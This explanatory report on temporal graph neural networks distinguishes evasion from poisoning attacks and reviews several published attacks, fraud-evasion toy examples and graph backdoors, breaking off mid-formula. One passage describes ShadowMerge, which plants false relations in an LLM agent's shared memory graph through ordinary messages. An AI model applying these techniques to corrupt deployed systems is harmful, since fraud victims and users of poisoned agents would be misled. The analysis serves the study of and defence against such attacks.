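# Evasion attacks on deployed temporal graph neural networks, and how they differ from training-time poisoning

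## What is a temporal graph neural network, and how does it run once deployed?

A temporal graph neural network (TGNN) is a neural network that makes predictions about a graph whose nodes and edges change over time. The nodes represent things such as bank accounts, people or products, and the edges represent interactions between them, such as payments, messages or purchases. *ROLAND* (You, Du and Leskovec, 2022) lists fraud detection, anti-money-laundering and recommender systems among the domains where such learning problems arise.

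A deployed TGNN processes new interactions after training ends, and in many of these domains almost anyone can create an interaction by opening an account or posting a comment. This makes evasion attacks possible, in which an attacker alters the input to a trained model so that it predicts wrongly. A poisoning attack instead corrupts the data the model learns from. How well either attack works depends on how the model works internally, especially on which parts keep changing after deployment.

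### Two ways to store a changing graph

Researchers call a graph that changes over time a dynamic graph. Payments among four accounts, A, B, C and D, can form one. On Monday, A pays B 50 euros at 9:00, B pays C 45 euros at 9:05, and A pays B another 20 euros at 17:00. On Tuesday, C pays D 40 euros at 10:00.

A snapshot model takes this history as input in the form of a sequence of graphs, $G_1, G_2, \dots, G_T$, one for each fixed interval. With daily snapshots, Monday's graph has edges from A to B and from B to C, and Tuesday's has an edge from C to D. Each graph is usually represented as an adjacency matrix $A_t$, a table with a 1 wherever one node has an edge to another in that period and a 0 everywhere else. An event-stream model takes the same history as a list of four payments, each recording the payer, the recipient, the time, and any further details such as the amount.

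The daily snapshots no longer show that only five minutes passed between B receiving money and sending most of it on, which might well interest a fraud investigator. Although snapshots lose this timing information, they often take less computation, as *FAST* (2026) notes. Event-stream models are now more common in research, according to *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?* (2025), but the accuracy gap between the two families is smaller than that might suggest. In *UTG*, Huang, Poursafaei and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of model on both kinds of data. They found that snapshot models were at least ten times faster at prediction than most event-stream models and competitive with several of them in accuracy. Two event-stream models were more accurate, which Huang and colleagues attribute to those models' use of the shared neighbourhood of the two nodes in question, a feature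 that a snapshot model could also adopt.

### From an event to a prediction

Many event-stream models keep a node memory, a vector that summarises a node's past interactions. *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs* (Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general scheme, known as TGN, and shows that several earlier models are special cases of it. TGN has three steps, which the payment from B to C at 9:05 can illustrate.

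The event first produces a message for each of the two accounts. For a node $i$ that interacts with a node $j$ at time $t$, the message is

$$m_i(t) = \mathrm{msg}\big(s_i(t^-),\, s_j(t^-),\, \Delta t,\, e_{ij}(t)\big)$$

where $s_i(t^-)$ and $s_j(t^-)$ are the two memories just before the event, $\Delta t$ is the time since the node's last update, and $e_{ij}(t)$ holds the details of the event, here the 45 euros. The function msg can be a small neural network, though Rossi and colleagues simply strung the inputs together in their experiments.

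The message then updates the memory:

$$s_i(t) = \mathrm{mem}\big(\bar m_i(t),\, s_i(t^-)\big)$$

The bar over $m$ covers the case where one node has several messages waiting; the model averages them or keeps only the latest. The function mem is usually a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard component for processing sequences. Pareja, Domeniconi and colleagues (2019), in *EvolveGCN*, write out its equations in full, and the line that matters here is a weighted average:

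$$s_{\text{new}} = (1-g)\circ s_{\text{old}} + g\circ \tilde s$$

The candidate $\tilde s$ is a proposed new memory, and the gate $g$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The model computes both from the message and the old memory. The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each entry of $g$ sets how far the matching memory entry moves from its old value (at 0) to the candidate's value (at 1).

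Finally, when someone wants a prediction about node $i$, the model combines its memory with those of its neighbours into an embedding, the vector on which the prediction rests:

$$z_i(t) = \sum_{j} h\big(s_i(t),\, s_j(t),\, e_{ij},\, v_i(t),\, v_j(t)\big)$$

The sum runs over the nodes with which $i$ has interacted, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are any fixed or slowly changing attributes, and $h$ is a learned function. The sum is needed because a node's memory goes stale while the node is inactive. Its neighbours may have been active in the meantime, and their memories supply more recent information. The sum also lets an event affect the embeddings of nodes that did not take part in it. Rossi and colleagues found that one round of combining neighbours was enough for high accuracy, since a neighbour's memory already contains some information about that neighbour's own contacts. A last small network turns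 one embedding into a label, or two embeddings into the probability of a link.

In practice, the model processes events in batches, with 200 events per batch in the original experiments. It predicts all the events in a batch using memories that contain only earlier batches. This delay keeps the events being predicted out of the inputs used to predict them, as Sajadi, Bahrak and Jafari Siavoshani (2026) explain in *A Hybrid TGN-SEAL Model for Dynamic Graph Link Prediction*.

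### Six architectures

Six designs of victim model (the model under attack) matter for the rest of this report. One is TGN, which in its usual version combines a GRU memory with attention, a learned weighting, over each node's ten most recent interactions.

*Predicting Dynamic Embedding Trajectory in Temporal Interaction Networks* (Kumar, Zhang and Leskovec, 2019) introduced JODIE, which has one recurrent network for users and another for items. Each network takes the other side's current vector as input. JODIE also projects a user's vector forward between events, so a shopper who returns after a month gets different predictions from one who returns the next day.

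*Representation Learning over Dynamic Graphs* (Trivedi, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2018) presents DyRep, which models the rate at which events occur between two nodes. DyRep separates lasting ties, such as a friendship, from brief contacts, such as a message. After an event, it updates each of the two nodes with a weighted summary of the other's neighbours.

The remaining three are snapshot models. ROLAND converts a network for static graphs into a temporal one by storing every layer's node vectors and updating them when a new snapshot arrives. EvolveGCN uses a recurrent network to recompute, at every snapshot, the weights of a graph convolutional network, whose layers mix each node's features with its neighbours' features. It carries no node vectors from one snapshot to the next. GC-LSTM (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2018) puts graph convolutions inside a long short-term memory unit, so that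 the neighbours' states affect what each node's state retains. A long short-term memory unit is a relative of the GRU with separate gates for forgetting, admitting and releasing information.

### What is fixed after deployment, and what keeps changing

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers inside functions such as msg, mem and $h$. The weights normally stay fixed after deployment, but the history and the memory keep changing. Rossi and colleagues specify that each event updates the memories of the nodes involved "even after the model has finished training". Standard benchmarks use the same arrangement, called the streaming setting. In *Temporal Graph Benchmark for Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs* (2023), a model may use test interactions that have already happened, but may not update its weights on them.

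A model does not need a learned memory to respond to new events. *Do Temporal Link Predictors Need Learned Memory?* (2026) presents a predictor built from little more than smoothed counts of past interactions. Each test interaction still enters the history and changes later predictions, while the weights stay fixed.

*StreamTGN* (2026) describes a system for running deployed temporal graph neural networks that keeps all node memories permanently on the graphics processor. After each batch of new edges, it marks the affected nodes and recomputes only their embeddings, which makes prediction with TGN between 4.5 and 739 times faster on eight real-world graphs.

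Researchers also test models in a "deployed setting", where the model receives no information from the test period. The name is misleading because a system in real use has to take in new data, and Huang and colleagues consider the streaming setting closer to real use. In the live-update setting, introduced with ROLAND and still used in *SiST-GNN* (2026), the model predicts a snapshot and then trains on it. Its weights therefore change, and an interaction it reads as input soon becomes training data.

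EvolveGCN is unusual because its convolution weights change at every snapshot, even after training ends. A recurrent network generates these weights, and its own parameters stay fixed after training. In one variant, EvolveGCN-H, this network takes node embeddings as input, so new interactions can change the weights. In the other, EvolveGCN-O, it computes each set of weights from the previous set alone, so graphs that arrive after training cannot affect them.

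### A toy account

A one-number model shows how memory can change a verdict while the weights stay still. Suppose that a bank's model keeps a single number for each account as its memory, and that every event has a value from 0 (harmless) to 1 (suspicious). The update rule is

$$\text{new memory} = \tfrac12 \times \text{old memory} + \tfrac12 \times \text{event value}$$

and the model flags any account whose memory is above 0.5.

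An account with a memory of 0.8 is therefore flagged. A harmless event lowers its memory to 0.4, which removes the flag. The next event is suspicious, with value 1, and raises the memory to 0.7, so the flag returns. Without the harmless event, the same suspicious event would have raised the memory from 0.8 to 0.9. The model's weights, which are the two factors of one half and the threshold, stay the same throughout.

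The rule is a GRU update with the gate fixed at one half and the event value as the candidate. ROLAND's simplest update has the same form, except that the weight on the old state equals the share of all edges so far that came before the current snapshot. If snapshots are of equal size, the tenth gets a weight of only a tenth. In a real GRU, the gate varies from event to event, and some events barely change the memory. *RAFT* (Dai, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) examined this while training TGN on messages between Wikipedia users and found that, for about 18 percent of the interactions the model had to predict, the latest update had barely changed the direction of either participant's memory vector.

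### Tasks and scores

TGNNs mostly perform two tasks. Link prediction estimates which pairs of nodes will interact next, such as which page a Wikipedia editor will edit. Node classification assigns a label to a node at a given time, such as whether a user is about to be banned.

For both tasks, researchers split the data by time, so that the model trains on earlier events and is tested on later ones. A random split would let it learn from events later than the ones it has to predict. The usual split is 70 percent for training, 15 percent for tuning and 15 percent for testing. Rossi and colleagues used these proportions in 2020, and *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active* (2026) still uses them.

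Several scores appear in the attack literature:

- Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. It says little when one outcome is rare. The Wikipedia data of Kumar and colleagues contain 217 bans among 157,474 edits, so a model that never predicts a ban is right 99.86 percent of the time.
- F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that deserve the flag) with recall (the share of deserving cases that the model flags). It is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, and is low if either one is low.
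- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is a related score that puts more emphasis on the top of the ranking.
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) suits link prediction. The model ranks the candidate partners, and the true one earns 1 divided by its rank. True partners at ranks 1, 2 and 4 give an MRR of $(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14)/3$, or about 0.58.

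You et al. prefer MRR to AUC for link prediction because pairs that do not interact vastly outnumber pairs that do. The choice of metric strongly affects how good a model looks. TGN reached an average precision of 98.5 percent on Wikipedia edits, but each true edit competed with a single randomly drawn alternative, and later work has criticised such alternatives as too easy to reject. JODIE, which ranked the true page against all the others, had an MRR of 0.75 on the same data and only 0.20 on song listening. Part of that difference comes from habit, since Wikipedia editors returned to the page they had just edited in 79 percent of interactions, whereas listeners repeated a song in fewer than 9 percent. An attack that lowers one score by ten points may therefore be more or less serious than an attack that lowers a different score by the same amount.

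### The vocabulary of attacks

A perturbation is a change that the attacker makes to the graph, such as a fake account, an added edge or a deleted one. The perturbation budget limits how many edges, nodes or events the attacker may change. For snapshot models, Budi and Amagasa (2026), in *Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs*, write it as

$$\sum_t \lVert A'_t - A_t \rVert_0 \le k$$

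which means that the altered adjacency matrices $A'_t$ may differ from the true ones in at most $k$ entries overall. White-box attackers know the model's weights, and black-box attackers do not. A surrogate model is a stand-in that the attacker trains in order to design an attack on a model whose weights are hidden. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MemFreezing*, give the example of an attacker on a social network who opens fake user accounts (nodes) and posts junk comments from them (edges).

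A white-box attacker can use gradients to find the most damaging changes to a model's input. The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Training computes the gradient of the loss, meaning its slope with respect to each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the slopes with respect to the inputs instead, and looks for changes that raise the loss. In a snapshot model, the inputs include the 0s and 1s of the adjacency matrix. A large positive slope at a 0 marks an edge worth adding, and a large negative slope at a 1 marks an edge worth deleting. In the toy account, the slope of the current memory is $\tfrac12$ with respect to the latest event and $\tfrac14$ with respect to the one before, so altering the latest event moves the memory twice as far. In a real model, the slopes are only a local guide, because they describe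 tiny changes while edges must be added or deleted whole, and because several changes made together can reinforce or cancel one another. They still worked far better than random changes when Budi and Amagasa tested perturbations on an email network of 167 people, with EvolveGCN-O as the victim. At the largest budget, their gradient-based method cut AUC by 60 percent of its original value, compared with 10 percent for random changes. They altered the data before training, so the result measures poisoning, but an attacker can compute the same slopes after deployment.

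## How does an evasion attack differ from a poisoning attack?

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates evasion from poisoning by when the attacker acts. Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training samples. Evasion happens during deployment, when the attacker modifies a test sample so that it still resembles the original but gets the prediction the attacker wants. Backdoor attacks, which plant a pattern during training and use it later, need control of both training and test data.

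These definitions fit images or emails, where each test sample is independent of the others. But the input to a single TGNN prediction can include the whole history of earlier interactions, so an evasion attacker can change the prediction about one account by adding events that involve other accounts.

### Two optimisation problems

Let $D$ be the training data and $H$ the history that the deployed model reads. Training picks the weights that make the training loss as small as possible:

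$$\theta^*(D) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \ell_{\text{train}}(\theta; D)$$

The evasion attacker takes these weights as given and looks for the altered history $H'$ that makes the model's predictions $f$ as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{H' \in \mathcal{B}(H)} \; \ell\big(f_{\theta^*(D)}(H'),\, y\big)$$

Here $y$ denotes the true outcomes, and $\mathcal{B}(H)$ is the set of histories the attacker can produce within the perturbation budget. A white-box attacker evaluates a candidate $H'$ by running the model on it once.

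The poisoning attacker leaves the history alone and looks for altered training data $D'$:

$$\max_{D' \in \mathcal{B}(D)} \; \ell\big(f_{\theta^*(D')}(H),\, y\big)$$

In the poisoning formula, unlike the evasion formula, $\theta^*$ depends on $D'$. Each candidate $D'$ requires training a new model, so the minimisation that defines $\theta^*$ is nested inside the attacker's maximisation. Comparing a thousand candidates exactly would take a thousand training runs.

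Gradients do not remove this difficulty. An evasion attacker needs only the slope of the loss with respect to the input. A poisoning attacker needs

$$\frac{d\ell}{dD'} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dD'}$$

and the last factor describes how the finished weights would move if the training data changed slightly. Computing it exactly means following the effect of that change through the whole of training. Metattack, a poisoning attack on static graphs, treats the problem in this nested form, known as bilevel optimisation, as Jeon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*. In their own attack on temporal graphs, Jeon and colleagues write the objective as a single maximisation and leave the training step out of the formula. On paper it looks like evasion, and it counts as poisoning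 only because the attacker acts before the victim trains.

### One account or many

The bank's one-number model from the toy example shows the nesting. It averages an account's old memory with the value of each new event, and flags any account whose memory is above 0.5.

A fraudster whose account has a memory of 0.8 chooses the value $x$ of the next event. The new memory will be $0.4 + \tfrac12 x$. This is lowest, at 0.4, when $x = 0$, so the best choice is the harmless event that removed the flag before. To plan this evasion attack, the fraudster needed only one formula with fixed weights.

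For poisoning, the example also needs a rule for learning the bank's threshold. Suppose the bank takes past accounts it has since confirmed as honest or fraudulent and sets the threshold halfway between the highest honest memory and the lowest fraudulent one. The honest accounts have memories of 0.1 and 0.2 and the fraudulent ones 0.8 and 0.9, so the threshold is $(0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5$.

Before the bank next trains its model, an attacker opens an account that behaves suspiciously but never defrauds anyone. The bank records it as honest, with a memory of $p$. For any $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8, the learned threshold becomes $(p + 0.8)/2$. A planted account at 0.4 raises the threshold to 0.6, and one at 0.7 raises it to 0.75. The attacker has to redo the bank's training calculation for each value of $p$. That calculation is trivial here, but with a real TGNN it would be a full training run.

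With the threshold at 0.75, the poisoned model does not flag any account with a memory above 0.5 and up to 0.75, whoever owns it. It would still flag the fraudster's account at 0.8. Evasion cleared only that account, and the effect is short-lived, because one suspicious event raises the account's memory from 0.4 to 0.7, above the original threshold. The poisoned model would still not flag the account at 0.7. It would flag it only after a second suspicious event raised its memory to 0.85.

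### Consequences and remedies

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker can create or alter events that the deployed model reads | The attacker can create or alter records that the developers will train on |
| Timing | After training, with an effect as early as the next prediction | Before training, with an effect once the new model goes live |
| Who is harmed | People who rely on predictions about the targeted nodes, and sometimes about their neighbours | Potentially everyone who relies on the model |
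| How long it lasts | Usually until newer events outweigh the altered ones | Until the developers retrain on clean data |
| How to find it | Inspect the incoming events | Test the model on trusted data and inspect the training records |
| How to repair it | Remove the events and recompute the memories | Remove the corrupted records and retrain |

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning attacks on availability, which can make a model unreliable in general, from targeted poisoning, which aims at a few chosen samples. A fraudster could in principle poison a bank's training data to protect a single account. An evasion attack, meanwhile, can affect more than its target, because a TGNN combines each node's memory with those of its neighbours, and some injections keep distorting memories for a long time.

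Testing a model on clean data doesn't reveal an evasion attack, because the attack leaves the model's weights unchanged. The same test reveals poisoning if the operator has data it can trust and knows roughly how well the model should perform. A bank that has only ever trained on poisoned records may lack both.

An evasion attack takes less work to repair than a poisoning attack, because replaying the event log without the injected events restores the memories and requires no training. Retraining on the log before removing those events would worsen the damage, because they would become training data.

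### Three poisoning attacks on temporal graphs

T-SPEAR, LoReTTA and HIA are poisoning attacks on link prediction. All three are designed for an attacker who does not know the victim model's architecture or weights, and the main experiments use a budget of 30 percent of the edges. The victim models are TGN, JODIE, TGAT and DySAT. The last two are built on attention; TGAT processes event streams without node memory, while DySAT processes snapshots. Scores are mean reciprocal ranks (MRR) multiplied by 100.

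None of the three attacks solves the nested problem. Each uses a heuristic about which edges matter to choose its changes, and the researchers then train a victim model on the altered data to measure the damage. A poisoner with the resources to search over training runs might do more harm than these results indicate.

Lee, Lee and Shin (2023), in *Spear and Shield*, introduced T-SPEAR, which adds edges that would be unlikely to occur naturally. The attacker trains a TGN as a surrogate, uses it to score pairs of recently active nodes, and turns low-scoring pairs into fake edges. Four constraints keep the fakes inconspicuous:

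- Their number may not exceed a fixed share of the number of real edges.
- Their timestamps follow the same distribution as the real ones.
- Both endpoints must have taken part in recent interactions, within a window of 1,200 edges.
- No node may receive more than a set number of fake edges, and this limit can vary over time.

The same few nodes tend to appear in many of the lowest-scoring pairs, so choosing pairs by score alone would violate the last constraint. Lee and colleagues instead use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to match the nodes one to one with the lowest possible total score. The attack then keeps the lowest-scoring matches. With a 30 percent budget, it adds 180 fake edges to each batch of 600 real ones.

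T-SPEAR requires a surrogate model and, in its original setup, access to the whole dataset, including the validation and test periods. A real attacker could hardly see interactions that have not happened yet. *LORETTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025) drops both requirements. Its attack, LoReTTA, uses only the training data and has two steps, deletion and replacement.

LoReTTA has 16 ways of choosing which edges to delete. One of the more effective uses temporal PageRank, which scores a node by how readily walks that follow edges in time order reach it. The attack measures how much the scores of all nodes change from one moment to the next and deletes the edges at the moments of greatest change. For each deleted edge, it then adds a fake one between two recently active nodes that have never interacted. The fake edges have plausible timestamps, and the attack spreads them so that each node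 keeps roughly its original number of edges. With no surrogate model to train, LoReTTA took about 6 minutes on the Wikipedia data, compared with 72 minutes for T-SPEAR.

The High Impact Attack (HIA) of Jeon and colleagues also combines deletion and addition, but starts from nodes. It ranks each node $v$ by

$$\mathrm{Impact}(v) = 0.5\,\Delta d_v + 0.3\,C_B(v) + 0.2\,d_v^{\text{intra}}$$

where $\Delta d_v$ is the recent growth in the node's number of connections, $C_B(v)$ measures how often the node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes, and $d_v^{\text{intra}}$ counts its connections inside its own community. HIA spends 60 percent of its budget on fast-growing nodes and 40 percent on nodes that bridge communities. A surrogate TGN then guides the choice of edges. The attack deletes edges that the surrogate rates in the top 15 percent for likelihood, provided that at least one end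 is an important node, and adds edges between pairs that it rates among the least likely 10 percent.

Combining deletion and addition made the attack stronger. On the Wikipedia data, HIA lowered TGN's score to 46.3, compared with 50.9 for deletion alone and 52.5 for addition alone. Choosing the nodes at random instead of by impact gave a score of 55.9.

The main results for TGN below use the most damaging version of LoReTTA for each dataset. The MOOC dataset records students' actions on an online course platform.

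| Attack | Data altered | TGN on Wikipedia | TGN on MOOC | Reported average fall, all models and datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPEAR | Training, validation and test | 80.5 to 60.0 | 61.8 to 48.2 | 18.9% |
| LoReTTA | Training only | 80.5 to 54.1 | 61.8 to 19.8 | 29.47% |
| HIA | Training only | 80.5 to 46.3 | 61.8 to 38.0 | 35.55% |

The headline figures for the two newer attacks, LoReTTA and HIA, are easy to misread. Pal and colleagues report that LoReTTA lowers performance by up to 42.0% on MOOC and 31.5% on Wikipedia. The MOOC figure is in percentage points, from 61.8 to 19.8, which is a relative fall of 68 percent. The Wikipedia figure matches their results only as a relative fall, from 80.5 to 55.2 with one version of the attack. Jeon and colleagues report that HIA lowers performance by "up to" 35.55%, but this is the average over 20 combinations of model and dataset. The largest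 single fall was about 65 percent, for JODIE on Wikipedia.

The averages also don't rank the attacks reliably, because the datasets and budgets differ. LoReTTA's stated budget counts deletions and additions together, but its procedure deletes a full budget's worth of edges and then adds one for each, which would make twice as many changes as T-SPEAR. The comparison between HIA and T-SPEAR is flawed because HIA alters only the training data, whereas the T-SPEAR scores that Jeon and colleagues list for TGN on Wikipedia and MOOC are identical to those that Lee and colleagues obtained by altering the training, validation and test data. Jeon and colleagues' scores for JODIE on Reddit, both clean and under several older attacks, also match Lee and colleagues' MOOC scores exactly, which looks like a copying error.

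Randomly chosen fake edges cause much of the damage that carefully chosen ones do. In the original T-SPEAR experiments, fake edges between random nodes lowered MRR by 14.7 percent on average, compared with 18.9 percent for T-SPEAR. Pal and colleagues repeated the comparison with fake edges only in the training data, and T-SPEAR was no longer more damaging to TGN than random edges. TGN's MRR on Wikipedia was 69.8 under both attacks, and on MOOC it was 31.9 with random edges and 32.1 with T-SPEAR.

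Deleting training data can have unexpected effects. On Wikipedia, one simple deletion method hurt TGN more than LoReTTA did, leaving it with a score of 49.0. Pal and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia editors keep to their own subjects, so fake edges between subjects lead the model to generalise, which undoes some of the harm. On the Enron email data, the deletion-only attacks raised TGN's score from 27.9 to between 41 and 54. These effects are hard to predict from a trained model because they depend on how a new model learns from the remaining data.

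Poisoners may not need to see much of the data. LoReTTA lowered TGN's score to 57.2 with access to only a fifth of the Wikipedia training data.

A defender might notice the attack, although Pal and colleagues describe it as undetectable. They ran four anomaly detectors on the poisoned data, and none had both precision and recall above 0.7. On Wikipedia, however, the detector F-FADE had a precision of 1.00 and a recall between 0.15 and 0.30. Essentially every edge it flagged was fake, which would be enough to reveal the attack, but it missed most of the fake edges and so could not clean the data. The test favored the detectors in one respect, because the method used to set their thresholds relies on knowing which edges are fake.

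Removing the adversarial edges was harder. When Pal and colleagues applied defences that filter out suspect edges, including the T-SHIELD method that accompanies T-SPEAR, TGN's scores fell further. Only about 30 percent of the edges they removed were adversarial. Because the attack was on 30 percent of the data, the filters may have done little better than removing edges at random.

### Why these figures do not measure evasion

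A clean experiment on the two kinds of attack would have four conditions:

| | Clean history at test time | Altered history at test time |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights from clean training** | Normal performance | Evasion |
| **Weights from poisoned training** | Poisoning | Both at once |

LoReTTA and HIA report results for the left-hand column, and T-SPEAR reports results for the top-left and bottom-right cells. None of them reports results for the top-right cell, where a well-trained model is attacked after deployment.

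The missing result cannot be calculated by subtracting the other results. T-SPEAR brought TGN down to 60.0 on Wikipedia when fake edges ran through all the data, and to 69.8 when they stopped at the end of training. On MOOC the order is reversed, with 48.2 when the fakes were everywhere and 32.1 when they were only in the training data. The ten-point difference on Wikipedia therefore cannot simply be attributed to the fakes in the later data. On MOOC, the model may have adapted to fake edges during training and then done worse when they disappeared. The two sets of numbers also come from different research groups, so other differences in the experiments may also contribute.

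A model trained on clean data has had no chance to adapt to fake edges, so it might handle them worse than a poisoned model does. It might also handle them better, because it has learned what normal behaviour looks like. Only a test with fixed weights can show which is true for a given model.

An attack that alters only the training data may harm predictions through node memory as well as through the model's weights. A model with node memory usually starts the test period with the memories it built up during training, so fake training events can distort its early test predictions directly, as an evasion attack would. A single MRR does not separate this effect from that of the weights. Lee and colleagues found T-SPEAR particularly effective against TGN and JODIE, and attribute this to distorted memories.

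Poisoning and evasion attackers also have different budgets. A poisoning budget of 30% of the Wikipedia training data is about 33,000 edges, spread over weeks. An evasion attacker trying to get one account past a deployed model may control only a handful of events, but can time them to arrive just before the prediction that matters. In the toy account, an event ten steps before the latest one carries less than a thousandth of the latest event's weight.

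Finally, MRR averages over the whole test period, which suits a poisoning attack meant to make the model fail in general. The Wikipedia test set contains about 23,600 edits, so an attacker who made the model completely wrong about one of them would lower the score by at most about 0.004 on the 100-point scale, even if that one error was the attacker's entire goal.

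## When does an event injected into a live system count as evasion, and when as poisoning?

A fake event that reaches a live system can alter the model's current input and its stored node memory. It can also alter the model's weights if the operator later retrains on the stream. The event counts as evasion when it acts through the input or the memory and as poisoning when it acts through the weights, so the same event can be first one and then the other.

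### One fake payment

Suppose a fraudster's account has a memory of 0.8, so the toy bank model flags it. The fraudster arranges a small, ordinary-looking payment from a second account.

In a TGN, the payment becomes part of the input. The embedding of the fraudster's account draws on the account's ten most recent interactions, which now include the fake payment. After ten more interactions, the payment is no longer among them, and this effect ends.

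The payment also updates the memories of both accounts. In the toy model, it lowers the fraudster's memory from 0.8 to 0.4. The difference from what the memory would have been without the payment halves with each later event and is about 0.0004 after ten, though a real GRU whose gate stays near 0 can preserve it much longer.

At the end of the month the bank retrains on its log, and the payment becomes training data. This moves the threshold, whether or not the fraudster wanted it to. If nobody has caught the fraudster, the bank records the account as honest with a memory of 0.4, which raises the threshold to 0.6, just as a planted account would, and helps other fraudsters too. If a victim has complained, the bank records the account as fraudulent, and the threshold falls to 0.3, halfway between 0.4 and the highest honest memory of 0.2. The bank then flags honest customers with memories between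 0.3 and 0.5.

### Corrupted memory

Corrupted memory resembles poisoning because it outlasts the event that caused it. In Dai and colleagues' MemFreezing attack, affected nodes keep their distorted state and pass it to their neighbours. By the usual definition, the attack is still evasion, since the attacker acts after training and the weights stay the same.

Some researchers use the words differently. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "poisoning attack" on AI agents that store what they learn from conversations in a graph of entities and relations shared by several users. The attacker uses an ordinary account to send an ordinary message, from which the memory system extracts a false relation. In one example, the graph links nitric oxide to the effects of a diabetes drug, and the attacker adds a contradictory relation of the same type to the same entity. When another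 user asks about the drug, the agent retrieves both relations and may give the attacker's answer. The attack succeeded in 93.8 percent of cases on average across three datasets, 50.3 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

Luo and colleagues call their attack poisoning, but they exclude training-time poisoning, and their attacker cannot retrain the language model. In the terms used for TGNNs, the attack corrupts stored state at run time, so it counts as evasion. The word "poisoning" is understandable, because the false relation stays in the graph and harms people who never dealt with the attacker. But a reader who takes it to mean corrupted weights would look for the damage in the model instead of the graph.

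Papers on temporal graphs also label the same attack differently. Lee and colleagues classify TGA, a gradient-based attack on snapshot models, as evasion, but Pal and colleagues list it among poisoning attacks.

### Models that keep retraining

If a model is retrained monthly, a fake event can count as evasion for up to a month before it becomes poisoning. ROLAND's live-update setting removes this interval because the model fine-tunes (trains a little further from its existing weights) on each new snapshot before it predicts the next.

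Suppose a bank uses this procedure with daily snapshots, and a fake payment arrives on Monday. On Monday night, the model fine-tunes by predicting Monday's payments from the graph and node states up to Sunday, with the fake payment included among the correct answers. The model then uses Monday's graph, including the fake payment, to predict Tuesday's payments, but the payment may already have changed the weights. On Tuesday night, the model trains on the fake payment again, this time as part of the input for predicting Tuesday's payments.

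You et al. set aside a random 10% of each snapshot's edges to decide when to stop fine-tuning. A fake payment in that 10% affects only how long Monday night's training runs, but it is still used as input in Tuesday night's training.

One feature of ROLAND may soften a single bad day. Each round of fine-tuning starts from a running average of earlier models:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{start}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

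With $\alpha = 0.5$, the starting point moves only halfway towards the weights learned from the poisoned snapshot, but later rounds begin from that shifted point, so some of the damage can carry over. You et al. chose $\alpha$ for accuracy, not security, and the best value ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 depending on the dataset and the update rule.

An operator who stops retraining to avoid the problem can lose accuracy. On 56 million payments between companies in Slovenia, a model that stopped training after the first quarter of the snapshots predicted much less accurately than one that continued.

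### Backdoors

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Dyn-Backdoor*, designed a backdoor attack for link prediction on snapshots. The attacker chooses a target link and a desired prediction for it, such as "this customer will buy this product". The trigger $g$ is a small pattern of links spread over several snapshots. The attacker plants it in part of the training data and adds it again to the live graph when the false prediction is wanted. The backdoored model $\hat f$ should satisfy two conditions:

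$$\hat f\big(M(S,g),\,E\big) = \hat T \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat f(S) = f(S)$$

Here $S$ is a clean sequence of snapshots, $M$ inserts the trigger, $E$ is the target link, $\hat T$ is the desired prediction and $f$ is a model trained on clean data. Under the second condition, the model performs normally on trusted data, so the usual check for poisoning misses the attack.

To find a trigger, a generator network proposes patterns of links, and the attack keeps only the links that matter most according to gradients from a link prediction model. On the Radoslaw email network of 167 employees, this allows about eight trigger links per snapshot when the aim is to hide a real link. The attacker needs some of the training data and access to gradients during training.

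Chen and colleagues attacked five models on four networks, poisoning 5 percent of the training data. They chose 100 target links, half of them real links to hide and half absent links to make the model predict. An attack succeeded if it flipped the prediction for the target link at a time step where a clean model would have got it right. They report success rates above 90 percent in most cases, with accuracy on clean data close to that of a clean model. The clearest exception was the DynRNN model on leaked emails from the US Democratic National Committee, where the attack succeeded 45.5 percent of the time, while a simpler gradient-based trigger reached 97 percent.

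The attack did worse in the transfer experiment on Radoslaw. Even when the attacker designed the trigger on the same type of model as the victim, the success rate for hiding links was 63 percent for one model and 75 percent for another. When the trigger was designed on a different model, the rate was sometimes only about 25 percent.

Some of the reported success might also come from evasion. The attack selects trigger links by their gradients, so the trigger could cause errors even in a model trained without it. Testing the same trigger on a clean model would measure how much of the success comes from evasion.

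Later training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied graph models that learn a series of tasks. Eight existing backdoor attacks grew weaker over 35 tasks as the models forgot the trigger. They then built a trigger whose effect on the weights resembles that of the legitimate first task. Methods that stop a model from forgetting old tasks therefore also protected this backdoor, which survived even though every later task was clean. The experiments concern node classification, and the attacker controls the whole training process during the first task. Someone who can only inject payments has far less control, so the result does not show that the effects of ordinary fake events would persist in the same way.

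### An experiment that mixes the categories

Budi and Amagasa combine an evasion method with a poisoning experiment in TIDGA, their attack on snapshot models. With the model's weights fixed, the attack looks for the changes to past snapshots that most increase the error on the final one, which is the form of an evasion attack. What distinguishes TIDGA from TD-PGD, the earlier attack on which it builds, is a weight for each snapshot $t$ of the $T$ snapshots:

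$$W(t) = \frac{T-t}{T}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,\beta(t)$$

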